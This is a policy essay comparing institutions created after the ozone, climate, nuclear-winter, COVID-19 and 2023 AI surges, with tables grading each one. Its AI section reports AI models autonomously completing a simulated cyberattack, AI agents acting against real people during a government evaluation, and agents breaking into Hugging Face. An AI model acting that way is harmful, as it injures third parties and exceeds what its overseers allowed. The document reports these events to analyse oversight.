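In the summer of 1988, senators sought much stronger laws. Robert Stafford, a Vermont Republican, proposed cutting American carbon dioxide emissions by 50 percent by 2000 and 75 percent by 2010. Wirth, who had organised Hansen's hearing, introduced a $4.2 billion energy bill that quickly gained 20 co-sponsors, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, an ally of the oil industry, supported one of the bills, though not its requirement that cars average 55 miles a gallon. The coal and car industries were expected to resist, and Congress passed neither bill.

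Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 16 November 1990. The Act requires federal agencies to coordinate their climate research and to send the president and Congress an assessment at least every four years, but it does not limit emissions. The day before, Bush had signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that required an end to CFC production in the United States.

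The government has often missed the Act's deadlines. It published five national assessments between 2000 and 2023, although a strict four-year schedule from 1990 would have produced eight. In 2007 a federal judge ordered the administration of George W. Bush to produce an overdue assessment, so courts can enforce the duty, though slowly. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 people working on the sixth assessment and ended the contract that supplied most of the programme's staff, but the law remained in force.

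### What the 1992 convention required

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro the following month. The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it does not define that level.

All members have to count their emissions, report them and draw up programmes to deal with climate change. Richer countries also have to adopt policies that limit emissions, with the aim of returning to their 1990 levels, and the richest have to help pay for action in poorer ones. European governments had wanted a firm target for 2000. The United States refused, so the negotiators put the end of the decade in one sentence and the 1990 level in another, and neither sentence required countries to return to that level by 2000. American emissions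 in 2000 were more than a tenth above the 1990 level.

The UN climate convention copied the structure of the Vienna Convention on ozone, with a general treaty first and binding protocols later. The first protocol, adopted in Kyoto in 1997, set binding emissions limits for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each member must submit a plan for its own emissions and report on progress, but is not legally required to achieve the plan. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that these plans must reflect a country's highest possible ambition, which narrows governments' discretion, although the opinion is not binding.

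The convention also lacks Montreal's procedure for moving deadlines by vote. Its members have never agreed on a rule for voting on substantive matters, so they decide by consensus, and a few governments can block a proposal. Even majority voting might achieve little, because fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, while CFCs had only a handful of uses.

### The United States in 2026

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the framework convention and the IPCC. No state had left the convention before. The country's second departure from the Paris Agreement took effect the same month. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States legally remained a member throughout 2026. The IPCC has no waiting period, and American officials had already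 stayed away from its meeting in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. American universities then formed an alliance to nominate scientists as authors, which keeps American expertise in the reports but does not give the country a say when governments approve a summary.

The ozone institutions fared better. While the United States was leaving the climate panel, it was still helping to lead the ozone panel. Two of the four co-chairs of the 2026 ozone assessment, David Fahey and Kenneth Jucks, work for NOAA and NASA.

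### The grades

| Institution | Does it bind anyone? | Money and staff? | Can members tighten it? | Still working in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Only to cooperate and monitor | Secretariat; little money for monitoring | Yes, through protocols | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, to fixed limits | Yes, with the Multilateral Fund since 1990 | Yes, by vote for listed chemicals | Yes |
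| IPCC, 1988 | No | Small secretariat, voluntary contributions, unpaid authors | Has no rules to tighten | Yes, with the United States leaving |
| Global Change Research Act, 1990 | Federal agencies, to research and report | Agency budgets; lost most of its coordinating staff in 2025 | Only by a new law | In force, but its next assessment is in doubt |
| Framework convention, 1992 | To report and adopt policies, not to a level of emissions | Secretariat and separate climate funds | By consensus, or through protocols that states may decline | Yes, with the United States leaving |

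The two cases are almost equal on the fourth question, which supports Downs's remark about the persistence of institutions. They differ on the first and third. The Montreal Protocol was also modest in 1987, since it left half of CFC consumption untouched and ignored several harmful chemicals. Its members could correct this at a meeting within three years because they already had limits in place and a procedure for changing the dates. The fund they created at the same meeting then helped bring in China and India. The climate convention's members have met almost every year since 1995, and each time they have had to persuade every government again.

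## Institutions that followed nuclear winter and COVID-19

Governments studied nuclear winter for about five years in the 1980s but set up nothing permanent to deal with it. After COVID-19, they created a European authority and an international fund, revised health rules, and agreed on the text of a treaty. The United States has since left the World Health Organization, where states negotiated the rules and the treaty.

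### What Congress ordered

A congressional committee held a hearing in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks, and from May 1984 Sagan, other scientists and their critics testified several times. Congress went beyond hearings in 1984, when the law authorising the next year's defence spending required the Secretary of Defense to review the science by 1 March 1985 and evaluate what it meant for nuclear weapons, arms control and civil defence. He also had to explain how he would use that evaluation and how the Soviet Union was using the findings.

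By then the National Academy of Sciences had completed an independent assessment, paid for by the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. In December 1984 the academy reported a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, but said it could not calculate them reliably.

Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, sent Congress the report it had ordered, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985). He accepted that smoke and dust from a major nuclear war could cool the ground roughly as TTAPS described, but denied that anyone could say by how much, for how long or after what size of attack. An advisory task force had told him that the evidence did not rule out either months of frost or no lasting effect.

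His most striking evidence concerned fires outside cities. Two researchers working for the Pentagon examined 3,500 hypothetical targets, each with its own vegetation and monthly weather. They found that such fires would produce less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. But about 60 percent of the smoke in the TTAPS baseline came from cities and suburbs.

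### Why the Pentagon left policy unchanged

Weinberger concluded that nuclear winter only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that the United States was already doing so through deterrence, arms talks and research on missile defence. He added that newer weapons were more accurate and less powerful. The total explosive yield of the American stockpile had fallen to almost a quarter of its level about 20 years earlier. He wrote that American strategy did not target civilians, and that studies assuming attacks on cities were therefore misleading. He also rejected the argument that fear of a nuclear winter would itself deter the Soviet Union, because nobody knew whether Soviet leaders believed in it.

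The point about cities was weak, because Weinberger himself listed Soviet political and economic assets among the things the United States had to be able to destroy, and many of those were in cities. Fires at ministries or refineries would produce smoke even if the attack was not meant to kill the people living nearby.

Officials gave uncertainty as their reason for waiting, but it can't have been the only one. In his preface, Weinberger recalled earlier scares about the global effects of nuclear weapons. Each time, officials had concluded that the basic policy would be sound even if the effect proved very severe. By that reasoning, better science would not have changed the policy. There is a serious argument for this position, because the more terrible a war would be, the stronger the reason to deter it. But the need for deterrence doesn't determine how many weapons a country should have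 or where it should aim them, and those choices partly determine how much would burn.

Congress was dissatisfied and ordered a second report for March 1986. That month the General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, published its own review, *Nuclear Winter*. A member of the military's planning staff told the auditors that target planners considered only immediate blast damage. An official in the president's science office said policy assessments were at least four years away. The same office objected to a draft of the review, saying that discussing policy at all gave the theory more credit than it deserved. The auditors disagreed and recommended that Congress keep watching the subject.

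### Research, joint studies and the United Nations

Federal agencies spent about $3.5 million on nuclear winter research in fiscal year 1985, and a new programme coordinated by the president's science adviser was to raise this by $2 million in 1986. The money went to studies of fires, smoke and climate models. Some scientists told auditors that the funding was too little for timely results, and the programme's plan specified no funding after the first year.

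Congress also recommended that the president propose a joint US-Soviet study of the problem during arms talks and later bring in Britain, France and China. Scouras and colleagues describe the joint study as a requirement, but the wording quoted by the General Accounting Office expressed only the "sense of the Congress", which does not bind a president.

Meanwhile, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a body of the world's scientific unions, had organised a study without waiting for governments. It brought together about 300 researchers from some 30 countries, including the Soviet Union, who published two volumes from 1985. The second, on crops and food, moved attention from freezing to hunger. Many countries would lose imported food and fertiliser as well as harvests, which the cold would destroy, so more people might starve in countries at peace than die from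 the explosions.

The UN General Assembly addressed nuclear winter in resolutions of December 1985 and December 1986. A group of experts then wrote the *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War*, which the UN published in 1988. They considered the evidence conclusive that a major nuclear war carried a high risk of disrupting the global environment. Their judgement was firmer than Weinberger's, although it concerned whether there was a risk rather than how large it was.

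### Why no standing body survived

Each of these efforts ended with a publication, and nobody asked the nuclear winter experts for another assessment. The expert panels on ozone and climate still produce new ones.

There was also no agreement on what a permanent body should do. To protect the ozone layer, governments could count and replace a short list of chemicals, the CFCs. Some people saw nuclear winter as a reason for huge cuts in arsenals, while others saw it as a reason to build smaller, more accurate weapons that would explode underground and start fewer fires. Most scientists whom the auditors consulted doubted that there was a simple threshold of 100 megatons for nuclear winter, so a treaty could not set the limit there. A body with real influence would have needed to discuss targets, which governments keep secret, and to get the agreement of the states that had the weapons.

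An assessment body could have worked without any of this, as the IPCC did before governments agreed on a climate treaty. But climate scientists had the support of national weather services and two UN agencies. Nuclear winter research depended on yearly grants, many from the departments that built or used nuclear weapons. When the research revived after 2007, much of the money came from foundations and disarmament groups, including Open Philanthropy and Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons. They kept the research going but could not give it an official role.

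### The official studies of the 2020s

Congress returned to nuclear winter in the defence act for 2021, which ordered a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The study's committee had to assess models of the fires, the spread of smoke, and the effects of soot on weather, farming and ecosystems. It completed its task with a report in June 2025. The committee found large gaps in knowledge at every step from the explosion to its effect on harvests, and recommended that agencies support systematic comparisons of models.

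The UN's new effort is larger. Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution for it with a coalition of 48 countries, according to *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. On 1 November 2024, 144 states voted for it in committee. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) lists France, Russia and Britain as the only votes against. China voted in favour, while the United States and the other nuclear-armed states abstained. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December.

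The result is the independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), its 21 experts serve in a personal capacity and cover seven fields, from nuclear physics to economics. They must examine local, regional and global effects over days, weeks and decades. The panel first met in September 2025, and its chair, Ana María Cetto, reported on its progress to diplomats the next month (Cetto, 2025, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*). It meets every three months, according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. *Hibakusha* is the Japanese word for survivors of the atomic bombings.

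In November 2026, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, described the panel's assessment as still under way. The panel must report to the General Assembly in 2027. Its mandate does not extend beyond that report, so it will become a standing body only if the General Assembly prolongs it.

When the United Nations announced the panel's members, it pointed to a risk of nuclear war higher than at any time since the depths of the Cold War. Attention to nuclear winter did not lead to its creation. The panel's deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, told reporters that he hoped to show through science that a nuclear war would annihilate humanity. Announcing that conclusion two years early could make the panel's findings easy to dismiss, as Sagan's opponents dismissed his because of his politics.

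### What ended with the COVID-19 emergency

Governments did far more in response to COVID-19 than in any of the other cases. They closed schools and borders, confined people to their homes and paid the wages of millions who could not work. They withdrew nearly all these measures between 2021 and 2023. The WHO ended its public health emergency on 5 May 2023, and the United States ended its own six days later. COVAX, an international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, closed at the end of that year after delivering almost 2 billion doses. Under the definition used here, only what governments created for later pandemics counts as a lasting result.

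### An authority and a fund

The European Commission created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in September 2021. In March 2020 some EU countries had blocked exports of masks to their neighbours, and HERA is meant to prevent a repeat. It watches for new threats, buys vaccines and other supplies for several countries at once, and pays manufacturers to keep production lines ready. Its planned budget was €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. Despite its name, HERA is a department of the Commission rather than an independent agency, so the Commission could set it up quickly and could also dissolve it without a vote in the European Parliament.

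The Pandemic Fund followed in September 2022, hosted by the World Bank. It uses voluntary contributions from governments and foundations to pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and training in poorer countries. The governments on its board are split equally between contributors and countries that can receive grants. The fund awarded $338 million in its first round, in 2023, and $547 million in its second, in 2024. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The two rounds averaged about $440 million a year, roughly 4 percent of that amount.

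### Health rules that bind by silence

Before COVID-19, the International Health Regulations already required states to report dangerous outbreaks. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted amendments that added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an international emergency in which a disease has spread widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The word "pandemic" had no legal meaning when the head of the WHO used it for COVID-19 on 11 March 2020, but it can have one today. States also have to name a national authority responsible for the Regulations. A new committee helps them comply but cannot punish them.

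Amendments to the Regulations take effect for every state that does not reject them by a deadline. This procedure is nearly as strong as the Montreal Protocol's procedure for moving deadlines, except that it lets states opt out. The United States did so on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The amendments took effect for most other countries on 19 September 2025.

### What the Pandemic Agreement obliges states to do

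The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The day before, 124 countries had voted for it in committee, none had voted against it, and 11 had abstained. The agreement is the second treaty adopted under the WHO constitution's article on treaties, after the 2003 convention on tobacco control.

States that join have to do four main things:

- **Prevention:** they draw up plans to detect outbreaks and to stop diseases from passing from animals to people.
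- **Research:** when they pay for the development of a vaccine or drug, they need a policy on attaching conditions that help other countries get access to it.
- **Production:** they promote factories in more regions and encourage companies to share technology on terms both sides accept.
- **Supply:** they take part in a network for distributing medical goods, and try to avoid stockpiling far more than they need.

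Many of these duties are qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate", which let each government decide how much to do. The agreement also states that the WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. Negotiators included that sentence because opponents in several countries had claimed that it could.

### The annex on pathogens and benefits

The hardest terms to agree on concern samples and medicines. A laboratory needs the new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, to develop a test or vaccine. Outbreaks often begin in poor countries, while the companies that make vaccines are mostly in rich ones. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign firms could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a system in which manufacturers that receive samples promise something in return, but it covered pandemic influenza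 and not coronaviruses.

The Pandemic Agreement would extend this exchange to other pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their current production of vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

Negotiators agreed on these figures but not on how to enforce them. Poorer countries wanted everyone who used a pathogen or its sequence to register and sign a standard contract. Richer countries with large drug industries feared that this would slow research, since scientists often download sequences from open databases within hours. The two sides also disagreed about what companies would owe outside an emergency. The dispute over contracts could have blocked the whole treaty, so negotiators moved the details into an annex and adopted the rest.

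The Assembly asked a working group to finish the annex for its meeting in May 2026. States can sign the Pandemic Agreement only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect 30 days after 60 states have ratified it. The tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and still took 21 months after its adoption to take effect. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would not have taken effect before 2028, even with the annex adopted on schedule.

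### The American departure

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop negotiating on the Pandemic Agreement. He had begun a withdrawal in 2020, but President Biden cancelled it before it took effect. This time, US membership ended on 22 January 2026, after the one-year notice period. The United States had been the WHO's largest contributor. The remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, a fifth below the original proposal, and agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 percent.

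A law requiring an office does not guarantee that it will be staffed. Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022, and it opened the following summer with a small staff. An earlier White House pandemic unit had lasted only until 2018, when the first Trump administration merged it into another unit, and Congress wanted the new office to survive a change of president. The second Trump administration left the office without staff in 2025, although the law requiring it remained in force.

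### The two cases graded

| Result | Does it bind anyone? | Money and staff? | Can members tighten it? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reports and research programme, 1985–86 | The Defense Department, to report | About $5.5 million planned for 1986 | Only through Congress | Ended |
| UN study, 1988 | No | Temporary experts | No rules to tighten | Ended |
| UN panel on nuclear war | No | 21 experts until 2027 | No rules to tighten | At work on its only report |
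| HERA, 2021 | No, but it signs contracts with manufacturers | Yes, from the EU budget | By decision of the Commission | Exists |
| Pandemic Fund, 2022 | Only through its grant agreements | Voluntary contributions, far below the need | By its board | Exists |
| White House pandemic office, 2022 | The president, to maintain it | Staff gone in 2025 | Only by a new law | Exists on paper |
| Amended Health Regulations, 2024 | Yes, except states that rejected them | Through the WHO, whose budget has shrunk | Yes, but states can opt out | In force since September 2025 |
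| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Only states that ratify it | No compulsory contributions | By amendments that states may decline | Opens for signature only with its annex |

The surge of attention to nuclear winter in the 1980s led to almost no institutional change. Its only binding result was an order to write reports, which the Pentagon could satisfy without changing anything. Attention to COVID-19 led to much more, but no single result combines binding limits, secure funding and an easy way to tighten the limits, as the Montreal Protocol did by 1990.

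### Why a treaty text took more than five years

COVID-19 had killed millions of people by the time governments began to negotiate. Yet they did not adopt the Pandemic Agreement until 64 months after the emergency was declared in January 2020. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the *Nature* paper on ozone, although the ozone hole had harmed hardly anyone by then.

Some of the delay arose because ministers and health officials were busy with the disease. The Assembly did not decide to start negotiations until December 2021, and the talks then took a little over three years, which is not unusual for a treaty with nearly 200 participants. The ozone negotiators had a head start because they already had a convention.

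COVID-19 harmed people directly, which may have made agreement harder. Each government felt responsible for its own sick and bought vaccines for its own people first. Rich countries had most of the vaccines, so poorer countries came to the talks with a recent grievance, while richer ones had learned how valuable a domestic drug industry was. Countries negotiating over CFCs had no similar grievance about hoarding, and a fund could settle their dispute over money by paying for new equipment. In a pandemic, a dose sent abroad in the first months is one that a voter at home does not get, and money can't quickly produce another.

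The order in which the results arrived supports this explanation. The Commission took 20 months to set up HERA, a step that required no other government to give anything up. The Pandemic Fund took 31 months and relied on voluntary contributions. The amended Regulations took 52 months and mostly concerned warnings and procedures. The treaty, which covers vaccine distribution, came last, with its most disputed part postponed.

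Fading attention probably mattered too. By the time negotiators reached the difficult articles in 2023, vaccines and earlier infections had made the disease far less deadly, and the WHO had ended the emergency. Few voters would have noticed if the talks had failed. The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and accepted another year of talks.

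## Institutions that followed the AI surge of 2023

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the United States had an executive order on AI, Britain had a government institute for testing AI models, and 28 countries had signed a declaration about the dangers. The ozone treaty came more than two years after the *Nature* paper, and the pandemic treaty more than five years after COVID-19 began to spread. But most of what governments set up for AI depended on the companies' consent.

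### Promises by the companies

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised at the White House to let outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft and share information about risks. Eight more companies made the same promises in September.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents promised to publish plans defining the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The companies chose the levels themselves, and no government could penalise a company for publishing its plan late or weakening it afterwards.

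These promises created no law or body, so they are not institutional results as defined here. They still mattered because the public institutes that test new models rely on them for access.

### An order with one hard requirement

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, and some of that work had started earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for instance, had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023 at the request of Congress.

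The new part was a duty for companies. Biden relied on a law from 1950 that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone training a very large model had to tell the government about it, describe how they protected it from theft, and hand over the results of safety tests. The duty applied above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate of that number is

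operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵, so the order was aimed at its successors. The government could read the test results but could not block a release because of them.

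President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, 2026), less than 15 months after it was issued. He did not need Congress to repeal it because, unlike the Global Change Research Act, it was not a law.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

The summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 produced two texts. The better known is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which the United States, China and the European Union supported. It states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. The signatories resolved to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again. They accepted no enforceable obligations, so the declaration does not count as an institutional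 result either.

The second text was more practical, and fewer governments joined it. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU agreed with ten companies to work together on testing new models before and after release. China did not join. The governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", so each was free to invest very little.

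### The British institute

Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, which had begun as a taskforce. The government created the taskforce in April 2023, appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair it in June and renamed it in September (Markson, *New AI Safety Institute seeks to 'prevent surprise from unexpected advances'*). The technology minister told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had been announced on 26 October (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023).

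The taskforce's original purpose was partly industrial. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave its job as to speed up Britain's capability in large AI models and help the country "build and adopt" safe ones. By November, safety had become the main purpose. In the foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), the minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

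All this happened after ChatGPT came out, whereas governments had decided to create the IPCC before Hansen testified. But the taskforce already existed when the extinction statement appeared on 30 May, so the statement cannot have caused its creation.

The institute can't compel anyone to do anything. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the goodwill of AI companies for access to their models, and that changing this would take legislation. The institute is well funded for a body of this kind, at about £66 million a year, and has more than 100 technical staff. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to crime and national security, leaving out bias and free speech.

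### The American institute and the network

The Biden administration announced an American institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it within NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. It survived when Trump revoked Biden's order because the Commerce Department had set it up separately. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

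The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The centre's director lost his job within days of starting in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety evaluations.

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official there blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings. This is a serious worry because the centre no longer publishes them.

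Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. Nine governments and the EU formed an international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members run joint tests and compare methods. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

### The part of the EU AI Act that dates from 2023

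The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for systems that select job applicants or decide who gets credit. A model that can write poems, computer code and legal advice has no single use, so it did not fit this approach. EU governments began to discuss such general-purpose models before ChatGPT, and their joint position of December 2022 left the details for later.

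The detailed rules came in 2023. The European Parliament added duties for developers of these models in June. In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups. Negotiators settled on two levels of obligation in December:

- **All general-purpose models:** developers have to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright.
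- **Models with "systemic risk":** developers also have to test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents.

The law presumes that a model belongs in the second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The 200-billion-parameter model above would qualify. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law and can add individual models to the group.

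These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office, which has more than 125 staff, can demand information, run its own tests on a model and restrict the model's sale in the EU. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, including American ones.

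### Two expert reports

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the science from Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer who had signed the extinction statement. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts, and a second followed in February 2026. The British institute provides its secretariat. The experts describe evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards but make no policy recommendations, and governments do not have to act on their findings. The United States did not back the second edition.

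The United Nations took longer. In October 2023 the Secretary-General appointed an advisory body, which recommended a scientific panel. Governments endorsed the idea in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections.

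Unlike the UN panel on nuclear war, the AI panel must produce a report every year. All UN members can discuss the report at the dialogue, including the many that were not represented at Bletchley Park. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules. The panel covers many of the same topics as Bengio's expert group, so governments now have two international assessments of AI, though they are not required to use either.

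### From safety to "action" and "impact"

The hosts of later summits had other priorities. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and concentrated on investment and public benefits. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain, which had started the series, complained that the statement had too little on national security and global governance.

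India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Its main themes were economic development and wider access to AI, and the United States endorsed its voluntary declaration. The summits had grown larger and catastrophic risk had become a minor subject at them, but a few months later it was back at the centre of political debate.

### The AI results graded

| Result | Does it bind anyone? | Money and staff? | Can it be tightened? | Position in late 2026 |
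|---|---|---|---|---|
| American executive order, 2023 | Agencies, and developers of the largest models to report | Agency budgets | By the president, who could also revoke it | Revoked in January 2025 |
| British institute, 2023 | No | About £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Needs a law to gain powers | Active |
| American institute, 2023 | No | $10 million a year | Needs a law to gain powers | Exists, without a permanent head |
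| EU rules on general-purpose models, agreed in 2023 | Yes, with fines | AI Office, over 125 staff | The Commission can change the threshold; new duties need a law | In force |
| International network of institutes, 2024 | No | Members' own budgets | No rules to tighten | Exists under a new name |
| *International AI Safety Report* | No | British-run secretariat | No rules to tighten | Two full editions published |
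| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | No | 40 experts, supported by UN staff | No rules to tighten | Exists |

Only the European rules do well on all four questions. They come closest to the Montreal Protocol, with a numerical threshold that officials can adjust as the technology changes. But the Protocol limits how much of a harmful chemical countries may use, while the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks without specifying how much risk is acceptable, so a company could follow the procedures carefully and still release a dangerous model.

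### The British tests of 2026

The British institute had its greatest influence three years after the surge that produced it. Its staff spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network, to test whether AI models could carry out a cyberattack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours and needed no human help. The computing cost about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, admitted that his staff had expected the test to last much longer. They had failed to "minimise surprise", but the government would have known even less without the test.

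The network had no human defenders, and the testers used versions without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models, so the result does not show that the models could break into any real company. But the institute considered the result a minimum, because the models had done original security research that it had not seen before.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, received these findings before they became public. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Although the institute called itself "highly uncertain" about the forecast,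 Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans for an international agreement.

The institute changed what a government did, but it could not control the product. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when the institute published its results. Its staff had tested an earlier version before the release, and OpenAI says it added stricter safeguards to the public version. Even if the institute's staff had found something worse, they could only have asked OpenAI to delay the release.

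Their access also depended on the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that it was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

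Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It stopped its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of the work could resume. The most capable public testing body in the world therefore could not run its most important tests for part of that summer and autumn.

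### New measures in 2026

Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it was not a response to the 2026 surge. Mondaq attributes it to new models that could find and exploit software flaws on their own. Under the order, companies can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days. The order rules out a licensing requirement, though companies may find it risky to refuse a request from national security officials.

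Even this order met resistance. The White House cancelled the signing of a nearly identical one in May after pressure from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett 2026).

The main American response to the surge came on 29 September, when six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to verify them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the audits and ensure problems are fixed. The accord has no formal enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's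 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord is more specific than the promises of 2023, but it shares their weakness of being voluntary. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition wanted mandatory audits and asked Congress not to override stronger state laws.

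States had already gone further than Congress, though not always as far as the coalition wanted. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required independent audits of the largest models. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

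Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. It can compel them to produce documents and testimony, using powers that long predate both AI surges.

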